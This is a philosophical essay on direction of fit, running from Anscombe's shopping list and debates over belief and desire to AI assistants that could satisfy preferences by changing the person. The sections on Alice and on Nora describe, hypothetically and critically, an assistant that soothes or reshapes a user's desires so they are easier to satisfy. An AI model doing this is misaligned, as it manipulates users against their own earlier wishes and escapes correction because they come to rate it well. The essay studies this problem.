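# Direction of fit and AI systems that satisfy preferences by changing the person

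## Two ways to end the mismatch between a desire and the world

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of mind and language for whether a mental state is supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match it. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is wrong and should change. When a desire doesn't match the world, the fault is in the world rather than the desire, and the person will usually try to change the world. This distinction matters for artificial intelligence because many designers build AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, and a capable system could do so in two ways. It could bring about what the person wants, or it could change the person until she wants what she already has.

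The usual illustration is a shopping list. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) describes a man going round a town with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same, so the difference between them shows only when something goes wrong. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, his record is mistaken, and he amends the mismatch by altering his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake lies in what he did. Anscombe imagines his wife pointing this out. He would hardly correct the mistake by changing the word on his list to "margarine".

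Sobel and Copp (2001) retell the anecdote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* to illustrate a view of belief and desire that they argue against. On that view, the detective's record is like a belief, which is meant to match the world, and the shopper's list is like a desire, which is meant to make the world match it.

Anscombe adds that the list stands in the same relation to the groceries whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. But who wrote it matters a good deal here. A man with his own list can change his mind in the shop, cross out "butter" and buy margarine without making a mistake. A man with his wife's list is carrying an order. An AI assistant is in the same position, though its list need not be on paper, since it must ultimately go by what the person wants. What, if anything, is wrong with the assistant changing that list when butter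 is hard to get? If the husband altered the paper, his wife would still want butter, whereas an assistant that changed the person's desire would remove both the mismatch and the complaint, because the person would now be pleased with margarine.

### Desires, preferences and satisfaction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she has to wait, she will feel the urge for it, find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and judge that tea seems a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention or a form of learning. The choice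 of theory affects what it would take to remove a desire. On the action-based theory, an AI could remove Nora's desire by ending her disposition to get tea, even if the thought of tea still pleased her, while on the pleasure-based theory it would have to make the thought stop pleasing her.

Most theories agree that a desire is for a state of affairs. If Nora wants tea, she wants something like "that I drink a cup of tea in the near future", so owning a cup she never drinks would not satisfy her desire. Even this description may be too loose, since she could fairly complain if the tea were stale or laced with arsenic. *Desire's Own Reasons* gives the plain definition of satisfaction, on which a desire for x is satisfied "just in case x obtains". Satisfaction in this sense does not depend on feelings, so a father who wants his daughter to be safe abroad gets what he wants if she is safe, even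 if he never finds out. A pill that removed Nora's craving would leave her calm, but it would not satisfy her desire, because she would not have drunk any tea.

Unlike a desire, a preference is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Nora can desire both tea and coffee and prefer tea. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) treats a preference as a comparison between desires. If a person ranks every pair of options in a finite set, and always prefers X to Z when she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a utility function can represent her preferences. The function gives each option a number, U(X), which is higher the higher she ranks it. Satisfying her preferences then means getting her an option with as high a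 number as circumstances allow.

Stated that way, the goal allows both routes. Suppose a woman has margarine in her basket, and her utilities are U(butter) = 10 and U(margarine) = 2. An assistant can raise her score from 2 to 10 by changing the world, swapping the margarine for butter. It can also change the person, so that U(margarine) becomes 10. If the assistant's objective contains only the score, the two results are equally good by that measure, and the assistant will choose whichever is easier to bring about.

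### Why AI designers aim at preferences

Designers who want a machine to serve human values have to express those values in a form the machine can use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual solution to rational choice theory, the economic theory that models people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. It gives designers a single quantity to maximise and a way to infer it from people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, collects people's judgements of a system's outputs, fits a reward model to those judgements and trains the system to score well on that model.

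The step from choices to preferences commonly runs through a formula known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. With two options, she takes butter over margarine with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(butter) − U(margarine)])). With β = 1 and a utility gap of 2, that is about 88 percent. A designer works backwards from the choices and concludes that someone who takes butter 88 percent of the time must value it 2 units more.

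Suppose that a year later the same person takes margarine 88 percent of the time. The inference now yields a gap of 2 units in favor of margarine, and this estimate of her present preferences is as good as the old one was when it was made. It doesn't show whether she changed because of a film about dairy farming, a doctor's advice or the assistant's steady efforts over the year to change her preference.

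Preferences are also morally appealing as a target because they seem to let people choose their own ends. Some philosophers hold that satisfying preferences is the only thing of intrinsic value, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few would extend this to every preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target, partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and partly because it is unclear what it means to align with someone once her preferences have changed.

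The best-known statement of the preference target comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's complaint is against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a faulty one would take steps to stop anyone interfering. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates the three principles that he had proposed as a replacement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

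1. The machine has one objective, "to maximize the realization of human preferences".
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Much of the protection comes from the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. Russell formalises this in an assistance game, where the human knows her payoff function and the robot must try to maximise it without knowing it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the payoffs the human might have, and updates it as the two interact. One result is that the robot never has an incentive to stop the human from switching it off, since her reaching for the switch is evidence about what she wants. This uncertainty guards against misreading her preferences but does much less to prevent the robot from changing them, because her payoff function is fixed in the basic game.

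Russell recognises this, and his open problems for the new model include making sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences so as "to make them easier to satisfy". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) goes further into the plasticity of preferences, his term for the way they seem to change with experience. He says it is hard to explain how anyone could rationally change their own preferences, since their future self would then be less likely to satisfy their present preferences about the future. Yet newborns have nothing like an adult's preferences, so people must acquire them somehow. A machine might exploit the same plasticity, gradually moulding a person through subtle influences on her surroundings. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda bring people to comply with existing power structures. The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because he also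 thinks we probably absorb many of our preferences from the people around us, and few would call all of that influence propaganda.

Franklin and colleagues say that any attempt to build AI on Russell's first principle is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change what people prefer.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant must decide which instruction to follow. People faced the same difficulty long before AI, such as when a friend asked them to hide their cigarettes and later asked for them back.

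In the second version of the story, Alice's assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about her health led to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her. She loses her concern, routinely eats badly without guilt, and is truly satisfied. "Final Alice", as Carroll and colleagues call her, endorses what the assistant did, though "Initial Alice" might have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative.

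Suppose that each week of reminders about vegetables leaves Alice at 4 on a ten-point scale of satisfaction. Soothing leaves her at 2 for each of the first two weeks, because she is still uneasy, and at 9 every week after that. Over two weeks, the reminders total 8 points and the soothing totals 4. Over ten weeks, the reminders total 40 and the soothing totals 76. A system that maximizes Alice's total satisfaction over ten weeks will choose to soothe her, even if it does not aim to harm her or sell burgers.

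The assistant may have changed either Alice's beliefs or how much she cares about the risk, and the story fits both readings. On the first, it persuaded her that her diet carried little risk, which was deception if the claim was false. If the claim was true, the assistant informed her, and her desires would be expected to change. On the second, she understands the risk as well as before but no longer minds it. We can check whether a new belief is correct by comparing it with the facts, but it is much less clear what standard her new indifference would have to meet.

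The outline of the story is also not enough to settle who was wronged. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the narrative around a case, while keeping its mathematical structure the same, can change our intuitions about it, sometimes so much that the influence seems desirable. Suppose Alice is instead in good health but has an anxious fixation on food that makes her skip meals and refuse invitations. She asks the assistant to hold her to her rules, but over some months it eases her out of them. She ends up content, though her earlier self would have been appalled. The sequence of requests, influence and approval is the same as before, but many readers will now side with the assistant.

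### What a principled line would have to do

Recent work on AI repeatedly raises this difficulty. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that gain compliance by shaping what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours fitting models to individual users, warns that such a model might slowly shift its users in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", in which the user comes to hold the system's objectives as their own wishes. Both arguments require a line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of ending a mismatch, and one can reasonably demand three things of that line.

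A rule for how an AI may satisfy preferences has to sort the clear cases correctly. It should allow fetching butter for a woman who wants it, but not slipping a sedative into her tea so that she stops caring about the butter. Teaching is ordinarily fine, even when a student who came only to pass an examination leaves with a love of the subject. Therapy that rids a smoker of a craving at the smoker's own request is fine too. A ban on changing people would rule out both the teaching and the therapy, and Kanwal and Tran observe that moral education and public health have long treated some shaping of preferences as legitimate. A rule that permits any change the person is happy with afterwards would allow the sedative if it worked well enough. A rule based only on the means would also fail, since the smoker's treatment may come as a pill.

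Sorting preference changes into acceptable and unacceptable ones is not enough without an explanation. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time, separates "legitimate" changes of preference, which an AI should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones that designers might want to ignore. These labels do not explain what makes a change legitimate. Without that explanation, a designer cannot extend the verdicts on butter and sedatives to a case like Alice's, where people disagree. The explanation also has to account for both versions of her story by identifying the feature that differs between the sick Alice and the anxious one.

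Finally, engineers have to be able to apply the line when they build a system. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the system can only infer a person's preferences and beliefs from behaviour, feedback and language. A rule against giving Alice any desire that a wiser Alice would reject may well be correct, but it gives an engineer little to test, because records of Alice's requests don't show what a wiser Alice would reject. The line also has to apply before the assistant acts, because once it has soothed Alice, she will rate it favourably, and asking her whether she is satisfied will reveal no problem.

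## What direction of fit means and how philosophers have defined it

Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". Later philosophers applied it to her shopping list example, mostly to explain what distinguishes beliefs from desires. Some of their definitions concern which side ought to change when the mind and the world disagree, and others concern which side tends to change. The two kinds are easy to confuse, but the choice between them matters for an AI that satisfies preferences. If a desire by nature lasts until the world matches it, then a desire that fades while the world still doesn't match it is odd. If the definition concerns only what ought to change, desires may fade all the time, and whether anything was wrong when they did is a separate question.

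### Platts and Searle on what ought to change

The best-known normative statement comes from Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), which Archer's *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* treats as the standard analysis. Platts wrote that beliefs aim at truth and that falsity is "a decisive failing" in a belief, so when a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change. A desire aims at coming true. If the world doesn't match a desire, that is "not yet a failing in the desire", and the world, "crudely", should change. Platts described this view without endorsing it, and he suspected that every desire contains some belief.

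It is unclear what "should" means in the claim that the world should change to fit a desire. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points out that there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit someone who wants to commit murder out of curiosity. Reading "should" as a claim about reasons for action doesn't help much, since it seems to imply that merely having a desire gives a person decisive reason to act on it.

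John Searle, who did most to popularise the term "direction of fit", explained it as a matter of responsibility. In *Intentionality* (1983), he says a belief is responsible for matching the world, so a person can correct a mistaken belief just by changing it. She can't fix an unfulfilled desire that way, because the mismatch is, "so to speak, the fault of the world". Searle compares the two directions to Cinderella shopping for a shoe to fit her foot and the prince looking for a foot to fit the shoe.

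Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, objects that "responsibility" is still a metaphor. Suppose one man believes it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to rain, and the day stays dry. In both cases the weather didn't match what the man had in mind. Searle is right that, if they are sensible, the first man will admit a mistake and the second won't, but this doesn't explain what makes the two cases different.

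Blaming the world is also odd. Frost imagines a person who can no longer get into last year's jeans and exclaims that they ought to fit. As a complaint against the jeans, this is petulant, since jeans can't notice that they are too tight or do anything about it. Only someone who can recognise a demand and act on it can be at fault for failing to meet it. Frost thinks Anscombe understood this and wasn't offering a theory of direction of fit. She placed the mistake in the shopper's performance, not in the groceries.

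If that is right, a desire can go unmet without anyone being at fault. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He goes home without any, but he made no mistake in buying it, because he never bought anything. "The world is at fault" is then at best shorthand for saying that somebody didn't do something they could have done and were supposed to do.

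### Smith on what tends to change

Michael Smith tried to do without both the metaphor and the "ought". In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he defends a view that descends from David Hume, on which beliefs alone never move anyone to act and a separate desire must always be present. He later uses that view to explain normative judgements, so he could not assume any norms at the start. His account is about what beliefs and desires do when a person has a perception with the content that not p, where p is any proposition, such as "there is butter in the basket":

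- A belief that p tends to go out of existence.
- A desire that p tends to endure, and disposes the person to make p true.

Sobel and Copp call this an admirable expression of what people had meant by the metaphor, but they give cases that it gets wrong. Fred is sure it will not rain. He sees black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure. Nicole is certain that God exists, and she remains certain while granting that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. If beliefs are states that tend to vanish under contrary appearances, Fred and Nicole seem not to believe these things but merely to wish them true, which is hard to accept. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is a bigger problem for Smith, because no appearance tends to dislodge it.

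Sue's case concerns desire. She roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but she changes teams with the results. When the 49ers start losing, her desire that they do well disappears. One could answer that all Sue wants is to root for whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp reply that she can only do that by forming a desire that a particular team win, and that desire disappears when the team starts losing. For awkward cases, Smith also asks whether the person would buy a ticket in a lottery with p as the prize. This test doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, and awarding them the win as a prize would not give her that.

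Frost adds an example in which a desire ends for a more sensible reason. Someone wants a car to be red now, sees that it isn't, and stops wanting it to be red now. She may then want it to become red soon, but that is a different desire.

Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, makes the same objection with a more serious example, adaptive preferences, or desires that change once a person sees that they will not be fulfilled. Law takes the example from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their own health as better than men rated theirs, although by outside measures the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were content with poor health because they knew that care was harder for them to get. On Law's reading, their desire for good health care disappeared in response to the facts. The ratings don't quite establish this, since a woman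 can describe her health as good and still want a doctor. But if even some of the women had stopped wanting care, their desire responded to the facts in the way Smith thinks beliefs do.

Law considers how far the words "tends to" protect Smith's account. They can't just mean "usually", because Smith is explaining what makes something a belief, and any belief without the feature would need something else to make it one. They could mean that every belief has a disposition that sometimes doesn't show. A lump of sugar is soluble even when it sits undissolved in water already saturated with sugar. Similarly, Fred's belief could have the disposition to vanish while his stubbornness blocks it.

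Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A lecturer draws two parallel lines on the board, checks with a metre-stick that they are equal in length, and adds the small marks at the ends that make one look longer. The lines now look unequal, but the lecturer still believes they are equal. Nothing is blocking a tendency to give up the belief, and there is no reason to think the lecturer ever had such a tendency.

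Frost objects instead to how Smith combines dispositions in defining belief and desire. For Smith, a belief is disposed to vanish on contrary perception, while a desire is disposed to persist despite it and to move the person to act. This doesn't show why a single state couldn't move a person to act for as long as it lasts and also vanish on contrary perception. Sue's support for the 49ers looks like such a state.

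### The circularity dilemma

Smith tests whether something is a belief by introducing a new mental state, in these cases a perception, and observing what happens. Sobel and Copp call this new state the "introduced state". The problem underlying these cases is what sort of state it should be.

Smith's wording, "a perception with the content that not p", requires only that things look a certain way. This avoids circularity. Smith wants to explain what beliefs are, so the explanation can't start from a belief that not p, even though a new belief that the basket holds no butter would tend to push out the old belief that it does. It can't start from perceiving *that* not p either, since nobody perceives that a road is wet without believing it. But a person can dismiss how things look. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles ahead on a hot, dry road, and have no tendency to stop believing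 that the road is dry.

Sobel and Copp try two repairs to Smith's account. The first is to say that the introduced state is a perception that counts as evidence against p. But the person herself would have to take it as evidence, and taking something as evidence is a belief, so the definition is circular again. The second is to allow any kind of state with the content not-p. A belief would then be whatever some such state tends to drive out. But such states also drive out things other than beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it. And if a woman who wants to see Paris becomes content with never having seen it, her contentment will tend to drive out the desire.

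The case of the contented woman is more relevant to the question about AI than that of the drivers. Her desire to go to Paris ended because her feelings about not going changed, not because she learned anything about Paris or her chances of going there. Alice's concern for her health ended in much the same way, after her assistant soothed her. We can use a purely descriptive account to record that the woman's desire ended, and perhaps what caused this, but not to classify the loss as a correction or a mistake.

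### Humberstone, Velleman and Archer

Lloyd Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) brings the norm back and looks for its source in the person's own mind. In Humberstone's view, people have standing intentions in the background about their beliefs and desires, and these intentions help to make them beliefs and desires. Frost sets out the two formulas, where B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that":

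Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

A person intends not to believe p, given that p is false, and intends that p come about, given that she wants it. If she believes there is butter in the basket and there is none, her belief is at fault because she intends not to hold false beliefs.

The formula for desire has trouble with unwelcome desires. Someone who is giving up smoking may badly want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. Any intention she has about this desire is to get rid of it. Humberstone acknowledges the problem and concedes that "intend" implies too much commitment, but he does not supply a better word. Frost considers a second problem worse. Intending is itself a desire-like state, so Humberstone explains the difference between beliefs and desires using something that already has one of the two directions of fit.

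David Velleman distinguishes regarding a proposition as true, as someone does when she believes, assumes or imagines it, from regarding it as something to be made true, as she does when she wants it or hopes for it. Frost objects that nothing in this distinction involves one thing fitting another. Velleman also draws a causal contrast, which he calls direction of guidance, between beliefs, which are caused by what they represent, and choices, which cause what they represent. This is too simple, because a man's belief that he is a failure can help make him one, and tomorrow's weather does not cause today's belief about it. Velleman's fuller version makes belief depend on mental mechanisms that keep track of the truth. This accounts for the belief about tomorrow's weather but, as Frost notes, no longer gives two opposite directions between the same two things.

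Archer starts from the assumptions and fantasies on Velleman's list. They represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, yet nobody has to give up an assumption because it is false. Archer concludes that the standard analysis confuses an attitude's aim with its direction of fit. When a person should revise an attitude depends on its aim, and belief aims at truth while fantasy doesn't. An attitude's direction of fit depends on the inferences it can support. For example, "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away" together imply that the professor is away. That conclusion doesn't follow from the order "Shut the office door!" and the same conditional. In inference, a belief that the door is shut works like the statement, and a desire that it be shut works like the order.

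Archer's test is cleaner than Smith's, and it groups assumptions with beliefs, as most philosophers want. But anyone who adopts it can no longer use direction of fit to decide who or what is at fault in a mismatch. The answer depends instead on the aim of desire, and philosophers agree much less about that than about the aim of belief.

### Whether a normative account can survive

Sobel and Copp think that normative accounts have the same problem as Smith's. If the norm relates the mental state to the world, a person ought to believe p only if p is true, but may properly desire p when it is false. This assumes that beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference that direction of fit was meant to explain.

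Nick Zangwill (1998) instead proposed a norm that relates the state to other mental states. A state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make it rational, and a desire that p only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. This brings back the difficulty of defining belief through another state. A perceptual experience that the person distrusts, such as that of the apparent puddle on the road, does not make any belief rational, and an experience that she trusts already includes a belief.

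Sobel and Copp's other objection is that the norm can't explain the difference between beliefs and desires, because it depends on that difference. Murder is wrong because of facts about the killing, and its wrongness doesn't explain those facts. Similarly, they think that if people should revise beliefs to match the facts but need not do the same with desires, that must be because beliefs and desires already differ in some way. They conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor that conveys the difference intuitively.

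*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) calls this verdict premature. It accepts that Smith's version is circular, and recommends that Humeans save the metaphor by adopting a normative reading. However, Kantians, who think reason can move people to act without a prior desire, can accept the normative reading too, so Humeans can no longer use the metaphor to argue against them.

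Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, offers such a reading and defends it against two of Sobel and Copp's objections. On this reading, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's formula for desire, which Gregory calls "unashamedly normative". A mental state is a desire that P if, whenever P is not the case, the state "gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason from the person's own point of view, whether or not the facts support it. For example, if a woman wants butter and has none, her desire gives her a subjective reason to get some. Paar thinks the account improves on Smith's and Humberstone's, and applies it to theories that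 define value by the attitudes that valuable things merit.

Gregory's formula doesn't depend on how long a desire lasts, so most of the cases above don't count against it. While Sue wants the 49ers to win, she has a subjective reason to help them if she can, even though the desire will be gone by half-time. The woman who wanted to see Paris had a reason to go only until she became content.

It is harder to say whether Gregory has answered the objection about the order of explanation, since one can still ask what feature of desires enables them to give reasons. But that objection applies to a theory of what desires are. Sobel and Copp agree that belief and desire are subject to different norms, and deny only that the norms make them what they are. The norms alone, if clear enough, could be very useful for working out how an assistant should treat a person's desires.

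### Law on two kinds of norm

Law concludes that those norms do not mirror each other. The norm for belief is the familiar one that people should proportion their beliefs to the evidence. A simpler rule, that people should give up a belief whenever appearances contradict it, would be wrong, since the lecturer who measured the lines *ought* to go on believing that they are equal however they look.

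Desires don't depend on evidence in that way. If a man wants cake and sees that he has none, it doesn't follow that he ought to stop wanting it. Law notices that people also hesitate to say the desire ought to persist until they know what it is for. Wanting cake may be harmless, or foolish in someone whose doctor has forbidden it, and wanting revenge may be wicked. The norms for desire are prudential and moral, whereas the norms for belief are epistemic, meaning that they concern evidence and truth. Law concludes that saying belief and desire have different directions of fit only means that they are subject to different sorts of norm in different ways.

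This removes the symmetry from the original picture. A belief that doesn't match the facts has failed by its own standard, but a mismatch alone doesn't make a desire fail by any standard. The desire can still be criticized on other grounds. Frost reaches a similar result by going through moral, biological and rational norms and finding none that applies in the same way to beliefs and desires.

Law argues against Smith's claim that no single state could have both directions of fit. Suppose somebody offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. You now have an epistemic reason to drop the belief and a prudential reason to keep it. These reasons don't contradict each other, because they are of different sorts. However, the example proves a little less than Law wants, because a reason to keep a belief is not a reason to make it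 true.

### States with both directions at once

Other philosophers have found better candidates. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with a list that can serve either as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is in the bag. Millikan then proposes that some representations have both directions of fit at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A common example is the honeybee's dance, which both shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. It would be fanciful to suppose that the watching bees reason from a belief about nectar and a desire for it.

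According to Searle, declarations have both directions of fit. In an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, a group's collective acceptance that squirrel pelts are money both represents the pelts as money and makes them money.

Laitinen, in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, replies that the idea of such representations breaks down as soon as there is a mismatch. Suppose a list says "bananas" and there are none in the basket. If the list has only one direction of fit, either the list or the basket should change, and then the two match. If it has both, both should change, so someone crosses out "bananas" while someone else puts bananas in the basket. Now the basket holds bananas that aren't on the list, so both should change again, and the process never stops. Laitinen doesn't deny that thoughts and declarations help to create institutions. A thought can bring about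 what it represents without having both directions of fit for the same content.

The objection doesn't apply where the two directions concern different contents. Gregory's later paper *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. If someone wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, her desire ought to fit the facts about whether there is a reason to read it, and it also moves her to make it true that she reads it. On this view, evidence about reasons could correct a desire. If a man wants to vote Conservative and a friend shows him that there are no good reasons to, he can rationally stop wanting to. Polls showing the Conservatives far behind don't count against his desire in this way, even though they make it unlikely that he will get the government he wants.

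Timothy Williamson holds a related view, that to desire something is to believe it is good. Miracchi and Carter discuss this view in *Refitting the Mirrors* and go further, arguing that attitudes and purposeful activities in general are subject to norms in both directions of fit. They think it is ethically important not to see action as essentially bending the world to one's mind.

### The handshake robot

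If some states have both directions of fit, direction of fit may be a matter of degree. An undated online essay, *Direction of fit*, develops this idea from a robot that its author heard about from a friend just back from an artificial life conference. The robot shook people's hands. It started with an expectation of how a handshake would go, and one parameter set how much it revised that expectation when it met an actual hand. At a low setting the robot kept its expectation and its handshake was forceful, while at a high setting it revised the expectation completely and its handshake was passive and weak.

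A simple formula for such a robot would be

new expectation = old expectation + k × (observed grip − old expectation)

where k is the parameter and runs from 0 to 1. Say the robot expects a grip of strength 8 and meets one of strength 4. With k = 0 it holds to 8 and squeezes. With k = 1 it drops to 4 and goes along with the other person. With k = 0.25 it settles on 7, giving way a little and pushing for the rest.

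The essay identifies this parameter as the direction of fit, so beliefs and desires are the same type of thing at different settings. It places strongly held religious beliefs near the desire end, because people make the world around them fit these beliefs. It notes that desires can move too, as when someone comes to like a food after eating it often enough. The author also applies the idea to chatbots. A model's refusal to discuss certain topics could be a desire that the assistant character avoid them or a deeply held belief that the character never discusses them, and the author considers the two descriptions equivalent.

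This account describes how Fred and Sue behave better than Smith's does, because it doesn't have to sort their states into two categories. Fred has a low setting for rain, and Sue has a high one for football. But the parameter leaves out which side of a mismatch is at fault, which is what Platts and Searle were trying to capture. If the robot that moved from 8 to 7 was supposed to learn how this person shakes hands, it was wrong to stop at 7 when the evidence was 4. But if its job was to give a handshake of strength 8, it was wrong to drop to 7. The movement and the value of k are the same in both cases, so which side is at fault depends only on the robot's job.

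People's desires also change in response to the world, sometimes as quickly as Sue's and sometimes over a lifetime of poor health care, so resistance to change can't be what makes something a desire. If beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, they differ in what counts as an error. When a woman finds no butter in the shop and stops believing there is any, she has corrected an error. If she also stops wanting butter, the empty shelf alone doesn't show that she was wrong to want it.

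## Whether direction of fit rules out changing the desire

If an empty shelf doesn't show that a woman was wrong to want butter, an assistant that makes her stop wanting it has not corrected a mistake. This suggests an argument against satisfying desires by changing the person:

1. A desire that p is satisfied only if p comes about.
2. When a desire and the world disagree, the disagreement alone does not put the desire at fault.
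3. Altering the desire ends the disagreement without bringing about p.
4. So a helper who took on the job of satisfying that desire, and altered it instead, has failed.

The first premise is half of the usual definition of satisfaction, which Zinke also adopts in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. The second comes from Platts, who adds, in a passage that Law quotes, that an unrealised desire is "not yet reason to discard the desire". The third generalises an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. The last step is a reconstruction, since neither Platts nor Wittgenstein was writing about helpers.

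The conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone. The second rules out an excuse. An assistant that removed a woman's desire for butter might claim to have helped her just as a friend helps a man by correcting his mistaken belief about when his train leaves. If the second premise is true, the empty shelf does not justify that claim.

### Wittgenstein's punch

The third premise would be false if a desire were for whatever makes it go away. Bertrand Russell held a view close to this in the 1920s. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, and Russell took the thing desired to be whatever ends the restlessness. Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then he had wanted the punch.

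Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, separates what would make the content of a desire true from what would leave the person satisfied. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, she may eat one and still be hungry, or she may get a cheese sandwich and like it better than she would have liked the ham. Baumann says the ham sandwich fulfils her desire, and reserves "satisfaction" for whatever quiets her. Zinke uses "satisfaction" for what Baumann calls fulfilment, and the first premise depends on Zinke's sense.

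A system that counts the end of a person's requests as a success relies on Bertrand Russell's account of desire. A user who no longer asks for butter may have got some, given up, or lost the desire through something like a punch in the stomach. Baumann nevertheless thinks that Russell noticed something important about how people know their own desires. If Annie never enjoys ham when she gets it, she has some reason to doubt that she wanted ham. So an assistant can reasonably treat her contentment as evidence about what she wanted, as long as it didn't produce that contentment in some other way.

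### Realising, extinguishing and replacing a desire

A helper can end a mismatch between a person's desire and the world in three ways, two of which change the person. It can realise the desire by bringing about what she wants, extinguish the desire so that she no longer wants the thing, or replace it with a desire that the world already meets.

Suppose Nora wants a cup of tea, a working bicycle and a visit from her brother on Sunday. She has the tea, but the bicycle is broken and her brother can't afford the train. Her assistant can get the bicycle repaired and find a cheap ticket. It can also make her stop wanting the bicycle and the visit, or make her want to walk to work and spend Sunday alone, as she will if nothing else changes.

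| What the assistant does | What Nora wants afterwards | Share of current desires met | Things originally wanted that came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tea, bicycle, visit | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 |
| Realises the two unmet desires | Tea, bicycle, visit | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 |
| Extinguishes them | Tea | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 |
| Replaces them | Tea, walking, a Sunday alone | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 |

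An assistant that maximises the share of current desires met has no reason to prefer the repair and the train ticket to the other two methods, and if either of those is cheaper, it will use that instead. If it counts the number of desires met, extinguishing scores 1, while replacing and realising both score 3. If it counts unmet desires, all three methods score zero. This last count fits the view in Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal.

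If satisfying stronger desires earns more points, replacing a person's desires can score higher than realising them. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unmet preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes her long for it to be even. The machine would score higher than anything the assistant could do about Nora's bicycle. But it gets the person nothing she wanted beforehand, and whether the new desires are worth anything to her is a separate question.

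### The object and satisfaction readings

The two scores in the table correspond to two interpretations of preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that what is valuable for its own sake depends on people's preferences. In Rabinowicz and Österberg's *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which it is valuable that people's preferences are satisfied, while Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the things people prefer are valuable.

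Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter version in Swedish, uses the example of people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. As long as they want this, they get what they want if and only if the forest survives. The satisfaction reading places the value in their getting what they want, so if nobody cared about the forest, losing it would matter only if it frustrated some other desire. Rabinowicz instead places the value in the forest's survival, and judges a world where nobody cares by the preferences people actually have. If they want the forest to survive even in that world, its survival has value there too.

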